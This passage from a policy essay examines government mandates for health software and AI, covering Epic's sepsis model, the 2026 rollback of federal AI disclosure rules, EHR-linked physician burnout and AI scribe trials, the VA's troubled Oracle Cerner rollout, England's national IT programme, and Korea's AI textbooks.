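- caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%
- missed the other 1,709.

Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of these cases. The model could have helped most with patients who had sepsis but had not received antibiotics in time, and it identified just 183 of them.

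Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 50%. Epic's documents reported 76% to 83%, while Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as it advised customers to do before using it. This is a fair point about the threshold, but changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, without improving how the model ranks patients.

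Part of the problem was that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected the condition. In a later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for a suspected serious infection.

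Epic released a revised model in 2022. STAT reported at the time that the model used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic recommended each hospital train it on its own patients. These changes address the main criticisms. But once each hospital has trained its own version, good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about another. A national test of the vendor's product would not solve this problem, which also affected the EHR's drug warnings.

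No law required hospitals to buy Epic's sepsis model. The model ran inside a certified electronic health record, but certification had not required Epic to show that the model worked.

### What the government changed in 2026

ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, set requirements for AI in certified health software that Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* calls the first of their kind. From January 2025, a certified product that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts included who had paid for the tool, what data its developer had used, how well it performed and which patients it was meant for. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

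ONC dropped both requirements in HTI-5, the October 2026 rule that also cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The rule takes effect on December 28.

The usability criterion survived, but probably in a weaker form. ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria in December 2025, and its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists safety-enhanced design among them. According to Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, officials argued that such criteria did little for interoperability and that market forces or other regulations could handle design better. That argument is weak because leaving a badly designed product is so expensive for hospitals.

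ONC's final rule kept its basic requirements on usability and quality management, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) adds that vendors will now attest that they meet the design criterion instead of going through formal laboratory tests. Gayed writes for investors and relies on Pennic's article for this, so it is not independent confirmation. The change would resemble what Leigh Burchell of the EHR vendor Altera expected from the proposal. She told KFF Health News that companies would still have to test products on users but would not have to report the results. If vendors stop filing test reports, researchers will no longer be able to check compliance as Ratwani and colleagues did in 2015.

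ONC justified dropping the AI disclosures by saying that clinicians rarely opened them, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other rules already covered the safety and fairness of algorithms. The government expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year. The more widely quoted figure of $1.55 billion is roughly what that annual saving is worth today if it continues forever, discounted at 7% a year. Ryan Howells, whose consulting firm advises digital health companies, told KFF Health News that federal regulations were the biggest obstacle to clinical innovation.

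Most commenters on the proposal opposed dropping the disclosures. The American Hospital Association said the information was critical to trust in AI tools and to patient safety, and the American College of Physicians gave a similar warning. Vendors were divided, although Burchell said their trade association still thought companies should be open about the data behind their tools.

Some commenters also argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers when it judged the disclosures. A doctor on a night shift is unlikely to study how a developer validated a model, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy it should. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, which leaves them subject only to a federal rule against discrimination. Without the disclosures, a hospital that wants the information will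 have to ask for it in its contract.

The sepsis model suggests how much such disclosures can help hospitals. Epic's own performance figures looked good, so a hospital that read only those would have been falsely reassured. If it had also seen how Epic defined sepsis, and that the model used antibiotic orders, it would have had good reason to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

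ONC accepted a similar argument about its 13 privacy and security criteria. It had planned to remove them all but kept them after most commenters objected, Gayed reports. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they lack the bargaining power to get such protections written into a contract. They will have no more bargaining power when they ask a vendor how it tested its AI.

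## Did the requirement cause clinician burnout?

HITECH probably added to clinicians' burnout (work-related exhaustion and detachment), but no study gives a good estimate of how much. *Déjà Vu?* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists burnout among the unintended consequences of EHR adoption. Doctors spend hours a day in the record and rate it as hard to use. But much of that work comes from billing rules, patients' messages and staffing decisions, and burnout was already common when the first HITECH payments went out.

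### How long doctors spend in the record

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 doctors in four states for a total of 430 hours. During office hours, the doctors spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and other desk work. The 21 doctors who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night.

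Observing doctors is expensive and may change how they behave. EHR logs avoid both problems because the software records each time a user opens a screen or places an order. In *Tethered to the EHR* (2017), Arndt, Beasley and colleagues analysed three years of logs from 142 family doctors in one Wisconsin health system that used Epic. They estimated that a full-time doctor spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day using the EHR.

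| Work in the EHR | Minutes a day |
| --- | --- |
| Reading earlier notes, test results and medication lists, and other medical review | 114 |
| Writing notes | 84 |
| Inbox: refills, results, patients' messages, calls and letters | 84 |
| Entering orders | 43 |
| Billing codes, logging in and other administration | 30 |
| Total | 355 |

Arndt and colleagues reached 11.4 hours by assuming a ten-hour clinic day, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and adding the 1.4 hours a day that the logs recorded in the evenings, early mornings and weekends. Most of the doctors worked part-time, so the researchers scaled their hours up. They also could not tell from the logs whether a doctor was reading the screen or talking to a patient with the record open, so they stopped counting time after 90 seconds without activity. Still, a medical student who watched 14 family doctors for 63 hours saw them using the EHR 40%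 of the time, close to the 45% of clinic hours in the logs.

More recent studies give similar or higher figures. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found nearly six hours in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, found about seven at five academic centres. The calculation compares all the time a doctor spends in the record, including evenings and days without clinics, with the hours scheduled for patients, so the result doesn't mean that a doctor looks at a screen for seven hours of an eight-hour day. The studies also cover different doctors and define time differently, so the figures don't show that the work has grown since 2017.

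The definition matters most for after-hours work. Arndt and colleagues defined clinic hours by time of day and found that 24% of EHR time fell outside them. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* used paediatricians' actual schedules and found 15%, or about 46 minutes a day. Emergency doctors work in shifts, which makes the boundary clearer. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* found that they spent more than a third of each shift at the computer, plus an estimated one to two hours after it ended.

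None of these studies measured how long the same work took with paper charts. Doctors who used paper also wrote notes, read results and approved refills, so the 355 minutes don't measure how much time EHRs added to the day.

### Does a badly designed record cause burnout?

In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout* (2019), Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues had 870 American doctors rate their EHRs on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire for comparing technologies. Users say how far they agree with ten statements about the product. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with 4 for the most favourable, and researchers multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score out of 100. A user who is neutral on every statement gives the product a score of 50.

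The doctors gave their EHRs an average usability score of 45.9, slightly worse than neutral. The average across more than 1,300 earlier studies of other products is 68, with Microsoft Excel scoring 57 and Google search 93. The scale is better suited to rating a specific task than a whole EHR, which may have lowered the score. In a small earlier study, 17 doctors gave scores of 68 to 70 after trying particular EHR tasks in a controlled setting. There is a similar gap between how EHRs do in certification tests and in real hospitals, where poor design can also harm patients.

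Nearly 46% of the doctors had at least one symptom of burnout. After Melnick and colleagues adjusted for specialty, working hours and other differences, each extra point of usability was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout. The average EHR scored 22 points below the average product, a gap that corresponds to about half the odds of burnout (0.97²² is 0.51). If the association were entirely causal, giving doctors an EHR as usable as the average product would reduce burnout from 46% to about 30%. But usability explained only 5.8% of the variation in burnout scores.

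A one-time survey cannot show that bad software caused the burnout. Exhausted doctors may judge the software more harshly. A badly run hospital may both understaff its clinics and set up its EHR poorly, which would produce an association between poor software and burnout even if the EHR did no harm. Doctors may also blame the software for paperwork that an insurer or employer requires.

Melnick and colleagues doubt that the result arose because burned-out doctors rate their EHRs more harshly, since emergency doctors and neurologists have high rates of burnout but rate their EHRs relatively well. This is only weak evidence, because the most burned-out doctors within each specialty could still give the harshest ratings. The survey also took place years after HITECH, so it had no comparison group of doctors unaffected by the law. It could therefore show that poor usability matters, but not that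 HITECH made usability worse.

### From a federal threshold to a box on the screen

HITECH most clearly added to the workload through the data entry that its measures required. One measure covered medication reconciliation, in which a doctor compares a patient's medicines with the list from another provider, for example after a hospital stay. This is valuable because a patient may otherwise take the same drug under two names. CMS required doctors to do it for more than 50% of patients who came to them from another provider's care.

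The software then had to count how often doctors compared the two lists. It could identify the patients who had arrived from elsewhere, but it could not detect whether a doctor had compared the lists carefully or discussed them with the patient. It needed a recorded action, such as a click on a box marked "reviewed". To make sure that doctors clicked, a health system could add a "hard stop", which prevents the doctor from continuing until the box is complete. Arndt and colleagues give this check, after a hospital discharge, as an example of a hard stop.

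Suppose two doctors each see 100 such patients. One compares the lists carefully for 70 of them but clicks the box for only 45, and fails the measure. The other clicks the box for 60 but compares the lists for only 20, and passes. The measure was a core objective in Stage 2, so the first doctor could lose a whole year's payment despite giving better care. The same incentive led providers to use "dead letter boxes" to meet the secure e-mail measure.

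If the rules add ten clicks or fields to each visit, at five seconds each, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day spends about 17 extra minutes on them. The real figure is unknown, since the logs do not separate entries made for the programme from those doctors would have made anyway. The interruptions may matter more than the lost time, especially in a short visit. Halamka and Tripathi, who call the EHR "an expensive Trojan horse" for new regulations, describe doctors trying to give empathetic care in 12 minutes while entering data for meaningful use, learning new billing codes and persuading patients to use online portals.

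Entering orders by computer probably took more time than filling in any single box. A doctor who once asked aloud for an X-ray now had to find it on a screen and fill in the details. Melnick and colleagues cite a 2014 national survey in which computerised ordering was the part of EHR use most strongly linked to burnout. HITECH directly rewarded computerised ordering, but the rule let other licensed staff enter orders, and Arndt and colleagues report that some health systems adopted stricter policies of their own. Hospitals also differ in other requirements, such as whether doctors must retype their password before sending a prescription.

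### Billing, messages and staffing

Comparing clinicians who use the same software in different countries helps separate the effects of the software from those of the health system around it. *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren, Downing and colleagues, 2021) compared clinicians in 348 American health systems and 23 abroad, all using Epic. American clinicians spent an average of 90 minutes a day actively using the EHR, compared with 59 minutes elsewhere, and received 34 messages a day, compared with 13. These averages can't be compared with those of Arndt and colleagues, which cover only family doctors and assume full-time work.

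Since the vendor was the same, the extra half-hour must come largely from how American health care works and how hospitals set up the software. HITECH is one possible reason, and billing is another. American insurers have traditionally paid more for a visit if the note records more, which encourages long notes.

In January 2021 the government relaxed those billing rules. For office visits, doctors no longer had to document a set amount of medical history and examination to justify a higher payment, and could instead bill by the difficulty of their decisions or the time they spent. If the old rules had been the main reason for long notes, notes should have become shorter. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy et al., 2022) found more bills for complex visits but no meaningful change in note length or time in the EHR. This is only weak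 evidence that the billing rules weren't the main cause, because doctors kept their old templates and habits, and their employers may still have wanted detailed notes in case of an audit. The finding also suggests that repealing a documentation rule doesn't quickly reduce documentation work.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health service for former members of the armed forces, is another comparison because HITECH's incentive payments did not cover it. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* observed 211 visits there and found that clinicians spent 35% of the average in-person visit on the EHR. Sinsky and colleagues had found 37% for the EHR and desk work in private doctors' examination rooms. The VHA has its own reporting requirements, so this comparison doesn't rule out HITECH as a cause of burnout, but it shows that clinicians can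 spend a similar share of a visit on the EHR without HITECH's payments. Doctors in Canada, where HITECH did not apply either, raise similar concerns. Tajirian, Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2020) studied the problem at a hospital there in *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*.

Patients' messages are a growing part of doctors' work. Between 2013 and 2016, the Wisconsin doctors' patients made about as many visits as before, but their use of the online portal rose by 62%. Many doctors had no time set aside to answer. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes a study that found messages from patients rose by another 153% between 2020 and 2025. HITECH helped create this work by rewarding providers whose patients went online. But much of the increase came after Medicare's bonuses had ended, and patients plainly find messages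 useful. The work becomes a burden when a clinic expects doctors to answer between appointments without help.

Staffing affects the rest of the inbox in the same way. A nurse or pharmacist can handle many refills, and an assistant can prepare routine orders. When a clinic cuts those jobs or reserves the tasks for doctors, the log shows doctors spending more time in the EHR even though the software has not changed. Some of the Wisconsin doctors had chosen part-time work to cope with the load. HITECH paid for software use and did not require clinics to hire anyone to help with the work it created.

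### Burnout rose and fell while EHR use kept growing

If EHRs were the main cause of burnout, it should have risen as they spread and stayed high afterwards. Shanafelt, West and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians*, have repeated much the same national survey since 2011. The share of doctors with at least one symptom was:

- 45.5% in 2011
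- 54.4% in 2014
- 43.9% in 2017
- 38.2% in 2020
- 62.8% in 2021
- 45.2% in 2023.

Burnout rose until 2014, while doctors were installing systems and learning the measures, which fits the complaint against HITECH. But 45.5% of doctors already had symptoms in 2011, the first year of payments, and burnout fell for six years after 2014 while nearly all doctors went on using EHRs. Doctors may have become used to the software, or the most exhausted may have left the profession and dropped out of the survey. The pandemic probably caused the peak in 2021. The requirement seems more likely to have increased burnout temporarily, during the rush to adopt, than to have had a permanent effect that accounts for most burnout today.

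### What happened when AI wrote the notes

Ambient scribes take over note-writing, so randomized trials of them can test one possible cause of burnout. If the doctors assigned a scribe become less exhausted than those without one, writing notes was probably contributing to their exhaustion.

Two randomised trials provide the best evidence. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX scribe, Nabla's scribe, or their usual methods for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe a Wisconsin trial of Abridge's scribe with 66 clinicians. All 66 eventually received the tool, but each was randomly assigned one of three start times, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

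| Trial and scribe | Time writing notes | Exhaustion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | No clear change (1.7% less) | 0.32 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 9.5% less | 0.23 points lower, just short of statistical significance |
| Afshar and Baumann, Abridge | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Share with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% |

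After-hours work also appeared to fall in the Wisconsin trial, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values produced by their calculations. The 20 minutes saved on notes held up under a similar check. In Los Angeles, doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which may have limited the savings.

The DAX result is puzzling because doctors became less exhausted without clearly saving time. They may have found it easier to listen to a patient without also composing a note. In interviews with the Wisconsin team, clinicians said they could concentrate more on patients and felt less mental strain. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who are pleased to receive a new tool may report feeling better for a while. The Wisconsin clinicians had also volunteered, so they may have been more enthusiastic about the technology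 than their colleagues.

Larger studies without random assignment also find modest savings. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled care, but their work outside those hours did not clearly change. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such savings were unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout found elsewhere. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found one such fall, from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but had no comparison group.

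*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the research in 2026 and found that the evidence on AI scribes was limited. Most of it concerns two products, Abridge and DAX, and the range of likely effects on burnout in a new setting included no benefit.

Scribes also make mistakes. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, 7,966 notes scored an average of 4.44 for accuracy, apparently out of 5. KFF Health News reported on a simulated test for the veterans' health service in which all 11 scribes produced worse notes than humans across five scenarios and often left information out. A doctor who has to find a missing symptom may spend as long checking the note as writing it. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente,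 told KFF Health News that correcting the notes was too much work, and worried that managers would fill any time saved with more patients. So far the increase appears small, at about one extra patient every two weeks for adopters in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues.

Even a perfect scribe would leave doctors with most of their EHR work. In the earlier log study, writing notes took 84 of the 355 minutes the Wisconsin family doctors spent in the EHR. The scribes in these trials did not answer inbox messages or remove the boxes doctors had to click.

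When CMS wrote the first meaningful use rules in 2010, few people expected software to draft a usable note from a conversation. The rules suited the software of the time, which could count only information that people had entered in the right field. Human scribes already spared some doctors the typing, but they were too expensive for most clinics. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where scribes cut documentation time by 36%. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes has since fallen from 250 to 35 as AI took over, saving $4.4 million. Unlike HITECH's measures, a limit on doctors' after-hours work could have rewarded the use of human scribes in 2011 and AI scribes in 2025 without regulators having to predict either.

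## What happened when governments chose the system themselves?

Governments that chose an EHR for their hospitals have mostly ended up with slow rollouts and few ways to change course. In the main American case, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave Cerner a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2018 without competition. By November 2026, the contract's limit had risen to $27 billion, and 19 of about 170 medical centres were using the system. England abandoned a national programme in 2011 after similar trouble. Both cases are closer than HITECH to a law requiring a specific AI system, because the hospitals had to use software they did not choose.

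### Why Veterans Affairs skipped the competition

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats more than nine million veterans and had run its hospitals for over 30 years on VistA, its own electronic health record (EHR) system. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) is testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reports that VA had tried three times since 2001 to modernise VistA and abandoned each attempt because of poor planning, high costs or missing functions. In 2017 VA decided to buy the system that the Defense Department was already installing, so that a soldier's record would not have to move between two systems when the soldier became a veteran.

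Federal agencies normally have to let companies compete for such a contract. David Shulkin, then the VA secretary, used an exception for decisions in the public interest. He said in VA's announcement that the Defense Department's purchase had taken about 26 months and that veterans could not wait that long.

Shulkin signed the waiver on June 1, 2017, according to a letter from the House Veterans’ Affairs Committee (2022), and VA signed the contract on May 17, 2018. If a competition would have taken as long as the Defense Department's, the waiver saved a little over a year. VA later stopped its rollout for about three years.

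CliniComp, which supplied records software to some VA and military hospitals, sued to stop the award. The planned contract covered about 1,600 sites in 48 phases, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Clinicomp International, Inc. v. United States* (2017). The court dismissed the case because CliniComp had not shown it could compete for work on that scale. By combining the whole system into one contract, VA also reduced the number of companies able to challenge the award.

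VA had reasons for choosing Cerner's product. The Defense Department had picked it after a competition, and after three failures, VA had good cause to stop building its own. But the military treats many young, healthy people, while veterans have greater medical needs than the general population, so a product that suited military clinics could still work poorly in VA hospitals.

### The orders that disappeared

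The VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, was the first to switch to the new system, in October 2020. A doctor ordering a follow-up appointment or a scan had to pick a location from a menu, and some of the locations did not match the type of order. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the signature and displayed the order as complete, but sent it to a holding area called the "unknown queue", which staff did not know about. The old system would have warned the doctor and refused the signature.

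More than 11,000 orders had gone to the unknown queue by June 2021, according to the VA inspector general's report *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). VA's clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 events and found that 149 had harmed patients. They rated the harm as major in two cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never received a follow-up psychiatric appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized.

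VA's deputy secretary disputed the report, arguing that most lost orders resulted from human error and that the 77% that were for radiology should not count as unfilled. The inspector general replied that staff still had to check each one. The objection is a reason not to treat 11,000 as the number of patients who missed care, but it does little to weaken the finding of harm, which came from VA's own clinicians.

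Every version of Cerner's product can use an unknown queue, and the inspectors found that customers had discussed it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA a usable warning before Spokane opened. Staff first reported lost orders four days after the opening, but Cerner did not add an alert for doctors until February 2022, and the problem continued after that. In June 2022 the programme's director told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 when they checked it that morning.

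VA nevertheless opened four more sites between March and June 2022, two in Oregon and one each in Washington and Ohio. It halted further openings in April 2023, except at a hospital near Chicago that it runs jointly with the military.

GAO interviewed 71 users at the first five sites in 2023 and 2024, and 58 said the system had increased risks to patients, Legis1 reports. In a September 2024 VA survey, only 13% of respondents agreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. The 71 were selected users, so their answers do not give a reliable percentage for all staff. But four years after the Spokane opening, the complaints were clearly not just from people learning a new system.

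### How much will it cost?

The full title of Oliverio's article, *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*, misleadingly compares that figure with a current cost of $48 billion. The $10 billion that Wilkie (2018) announced in *VA signs contract with Cerner for an electronic health record system* was the most VA could pay Cerner over ten years. The $48 billion also covers spending outside the contract. Of the $13.84 billion that VA had committed by March 2025, only $5.85 billion was for the EHR contract. Most of the rest was for computer infrastructure, programme management and the health service's own work.

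A fairer comparison is between the old contract limit of $10 billion and the new one of $27 billion. Estimates for the whole programme have moved in both directions:

| Date | Estimate by | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Institute for Defense Analyses | $49.8 billion: $32.7 billion to install over 13 years, $17.1 billion to run for 15 |
| September 2025 | VA | $37.2 billion |
| September 2026 | VA | About $48 billion: $37 billion to install by 2031, $11 billion to run |
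| November 2026 | VA | $56.5 billion |

MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question VA’s EHRM Program Cost Estimate as April Restart Nears* describes the $37.2 billion as a life cycle cost, but that amount almost equals the installation part of the next year's figure, so it may not include the cost of running the system. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO is still waiting for the records behind the latest figure.

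At $37 billion, installation would cost an average of about $218 million for each of the 170 medical centres, including its clinics. That is slightly more than the most expensive hospital systems cost in 2009, and prices have risen considerably since then. VA's failure to forecast or explain the cost is easier to criticise than the cost itself.

### The restart in 2026

VA deployed its new electronic health record at 13 sites in six months of 2026, after taking more than three years to deploy it at the first six. It plans 26 more deployments in 2027, according to GAO's November update, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) gives November 2031 as the target for finishing, which would require about 32 deployments a year from 2028.

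The rollout shows signs of improvement. VA now uses the same processes at each site, and its officials say reports of problems have fallen with each launch. *VA accelerates electronic health record rollout*, published by the veterans' organisation DAV shortly after the restart, reported VA's figures of four outages since December 2025 and almost two years without a major incident. But most of that period came before the new sites started using the system. VA also says the four Michigan hospitals that started first in 2026 are generally meeting their targets. GAO has not checked whether those targets are good measures or whether the data are reliable, and VA has not finished its survey of users.

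Harris notes that VA had also not arranged the independent test of the system in real use that GAO recommended in 2023. In November, an association of VA doctors and dentists asked for a pause until independent safety reviews and repairs were complete, according to Graham (2026) in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*. At a hearing in September, a congressman cited reports that one site had cancelled about 300 dermatology referrals after switching to the system, some for patients with cancer. VA's chief medical officer could not explain the cancellations.

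### England's National Programme for IT

England also chose systems centrally, on a larger scale. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which was meant to give every patient of the National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record. The government divided the country into five regions and gave each a single contractor for about ten years. Accenture won two regions, and BT, CSC and Fujitsu won one each. Hospitals were expected to take the software their region's contractor supplied. In practice, this came to mean either Cerner's product or Lorenzo, which its maker, iSoft, had not finished.

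Lorenzo arrived years late, and many hospitals found that the standard product did not suit how they worked. Accenture gave up its regions in 2006, and the government ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after talks on new terms failed. BT and CSC were then the only regional contractors left, so the government was in a weak position to bargain with them.

In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been good value. That September, the government announced it would dismantle the programme and let hospitals choose their own systems. Two years later, a parliamentary committee found that no hospital trust had a fully working version of Lorenzo.

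The programme cost less than first planned, partly because it delivered much less. In 2006, auditors estimated the full cost at £12.4 billion, and the government's final forecast was £9.8 billion. By March 2012 the government had spent £7.3 billion, and it estimated the benefits up to then at £3.7 billion.

Other parts of the programme worked, including a national network for the NHS, a secure e-mail service and the system behind electronic prescriptions. By the end of 2007 every acute hospital trust in England could also store and view X-rays and other scans digitally. This is probably the best example of a system that was successfully chosen centrally. Scans already had a standard file format, and radiologists in different hospitals do much the same work. A detailed care record has to fit the routines of every ward and clinic, which vary far more.

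### Epic in Denmark, Finland and Norway

Public authorities around Copenhagen, Helsinki and Trondheim each chose Epic's health record system through a competition. Hospitals began using it in 2016 in Denmark, 2018 in Finland and 2022 in Norway. Danish staff complained of slower work, badly translated terms and a poor connection to the national list of patients' medicines. In Finland, hundreds of doctors complained to the health regulator. In Norway, thousands of letters to patients and other clinics went unsent.

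Abulibdeh and colleagues go too far when they argue from these installations, which they call failures, that Epic's American success reflects the structure of the market and not better technology. Some of the Danish trouble came from adapting an American product to another country's health service. Danish doctors, for example, were used to dictating notes for secretaries to type, and now had to enter much more themselves. The hospitals later corrected translations and improved the link to the medicines list, which suggests that these faults were not built into the product. But a vendor that sells abroad is responsible for some of that adaptation, and an order or letter that disappears without warning is dangerous in any country.

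The authorities had compared several products and still had these problems. A competition might have got the VA a better price, but it would not have guaranteed that the software suited the staff in Spokane.

### Central choice or subsidised choice?

The best argument for central choice is that a single system makes records easier to share, and Dix and colleagues' research on hospitals with the same vendor supports it. VA and the Defense Department now use the same product, although each has configured it differently. But many veterans also see private doctors, whose records are often in another vendor's system, so VA still needs to exchange records well across vendors.

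Adoption was faster under HITECH than at VA. Nearly all hospitals had a certified EHR about a decade after the first HITECH payments, while VA has installed its new system in about a ninth of its medical centres in eight years. The comparison is a little unfair to VA, which was replacing a working electronic system rather than paper records. The Defense Department finished installing the same product in about seven years.

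Subsidised buyers also had more choice. A hospital under HITECH could reject a product that did not suit it, at least before it signed a contract. Staff in Spokane could only report problems to a department that had already committed to the vendor. Choice matters less where users do nearly identical work, as England's radiologists did.

A single large buyer can demand a discount before it signs a contract, but afterwards the vendor has the advantage. In 2022, just after Oracle bought Cerner, Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's chief executive, told Congress that the company was prepared to bear cost overruns. When VA raised the contract's limit by $17 billion in 2026, its deputy secretary could not tell Congress how the negotiations had taken account of that promise. Graham (2026), in *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul’s ballooning costs*, reports that a House committee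 voted 19–0 to subpoena Sicilia and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison. Hughes (2026), in *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*, reports that in November Sicilia defended the increase by saying that the project had grown. HITECH, by contrast, paid hospitals by a fixed formula, so they, rather than the federal government, had to absorb any overruns.

One advantage of central choice is that a government installing a system in stages can stop when something goes wrong. Because VA paused its rollout, the unknown queue affected a handful of sites rather than 170. HITECH's deadlines applied to thousands of hospitals at once, and no official could halt installations of a faulty product while the vendor repaired it.

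Leaving the vendor is much harder than pausing. In 2025 VA acknowledged that its contract would expire in May 2028, before some hospitals had the system, according to Washington Technology's *VA needs updated cost estimate and rollout schedule for EHR, watchdog says* (2025). VA could have asked for new bids for the remaining hospitals, but if another vendor had won, it would have had two modern systems as well as VistA. In August 2026 VA extended Oracle's contract to May 2031, GovConWire's *VA Expands Oracle EHR Modernization Contract By Nearly $17B* reports. A single hospital also finds it hard to leave its vendor, but its decision does not commit a national health service.

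Patients suffer from failures under either arrangement, but the financial loss falls on different people. Batt and Appelbaum argue that under HITECH, hospitals often paid for software faults. At VA, taxpayers pay for most of the extra work because the contract pays Oracle for its time and materials. England tried to make its contractors bear the risk by paying them only when they delivered working systems. This protected public money for a while, and Accenture set aside about $450 million for expected losses. But it also gave contractors a reason to leave when the work proved harder than expected, and the government then had to find someone else to finish it.

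## What happened when laws put AI systems in schools?

South Korea planned to have every school use AI textbooks from March 2025, but its parliament removed their legal status as textbooks that August. Schools could drop the software easily because few had come to depend on it. The publishers had more to lose because, by their own estimate, they had invested 800 billion won (about $520 million). In the United States, several states passed gun detection laws with conditions that only one company, ZeroEyes, appeared to meet. A Georgia bill to require weapons detection in every public school came close to passing but failed in 2026.

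### How software became a textbook

Korean schools already had digital textbooks, which came automatically with the printed ones and added videos and other media. But in 2022 the share of pupils who logged in ranged from only 8.7% in high schools to 15.2% in middle schools, according to the Ministry of Education's *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), the plan for AI textbooks. The ministry hoped pupils would make more use of a textbook that adapted to them. An AI textbook would test what each pupil knew, recommend exercises, answer questions as a tutor would, and show the teacher who was falling behind.

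The ministry scheduled maths, English, computing and special-needs Korean for March 2025, with other subjects such as science and history to follow by 2028. It left out art, music, physical education and moral education, along with the first two years of primary school.

The ministry changed the legal definition of a textbook to make the software compulsory. Schools had to use textbooks, but the existing rules listed only books, recordings, videos and "electronic works". The Ministry of Education's draft decree, *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안* (2023), added a definition of digital textbooks, which would use "intelligent information technology", including AI, to suit lessons to each pupil. As a presidential decree, it did not need a vote in parliament.

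The decree also added a technical review to the approval process, since the existing review of a book's content could not show whether software worked. Only companies that had published educational books could apply, and until 2029 a technology company could take part only as a publisher's partner. This rule openly favoured established vendors, whereas HITECH's certification costs probably favoured them unintentionally. The ministry had approved 76 AI textbooks before the launch, according to The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms*, and each school could choose among those for its subjects and grades.

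The plan handled data better than HITECH did. It included a public store for pupils' learning data in standard formats, so a pupil's record would still be useful if the school changed publishers. By contrast, an American hospital that changes vendors still has to pay to convert its records.

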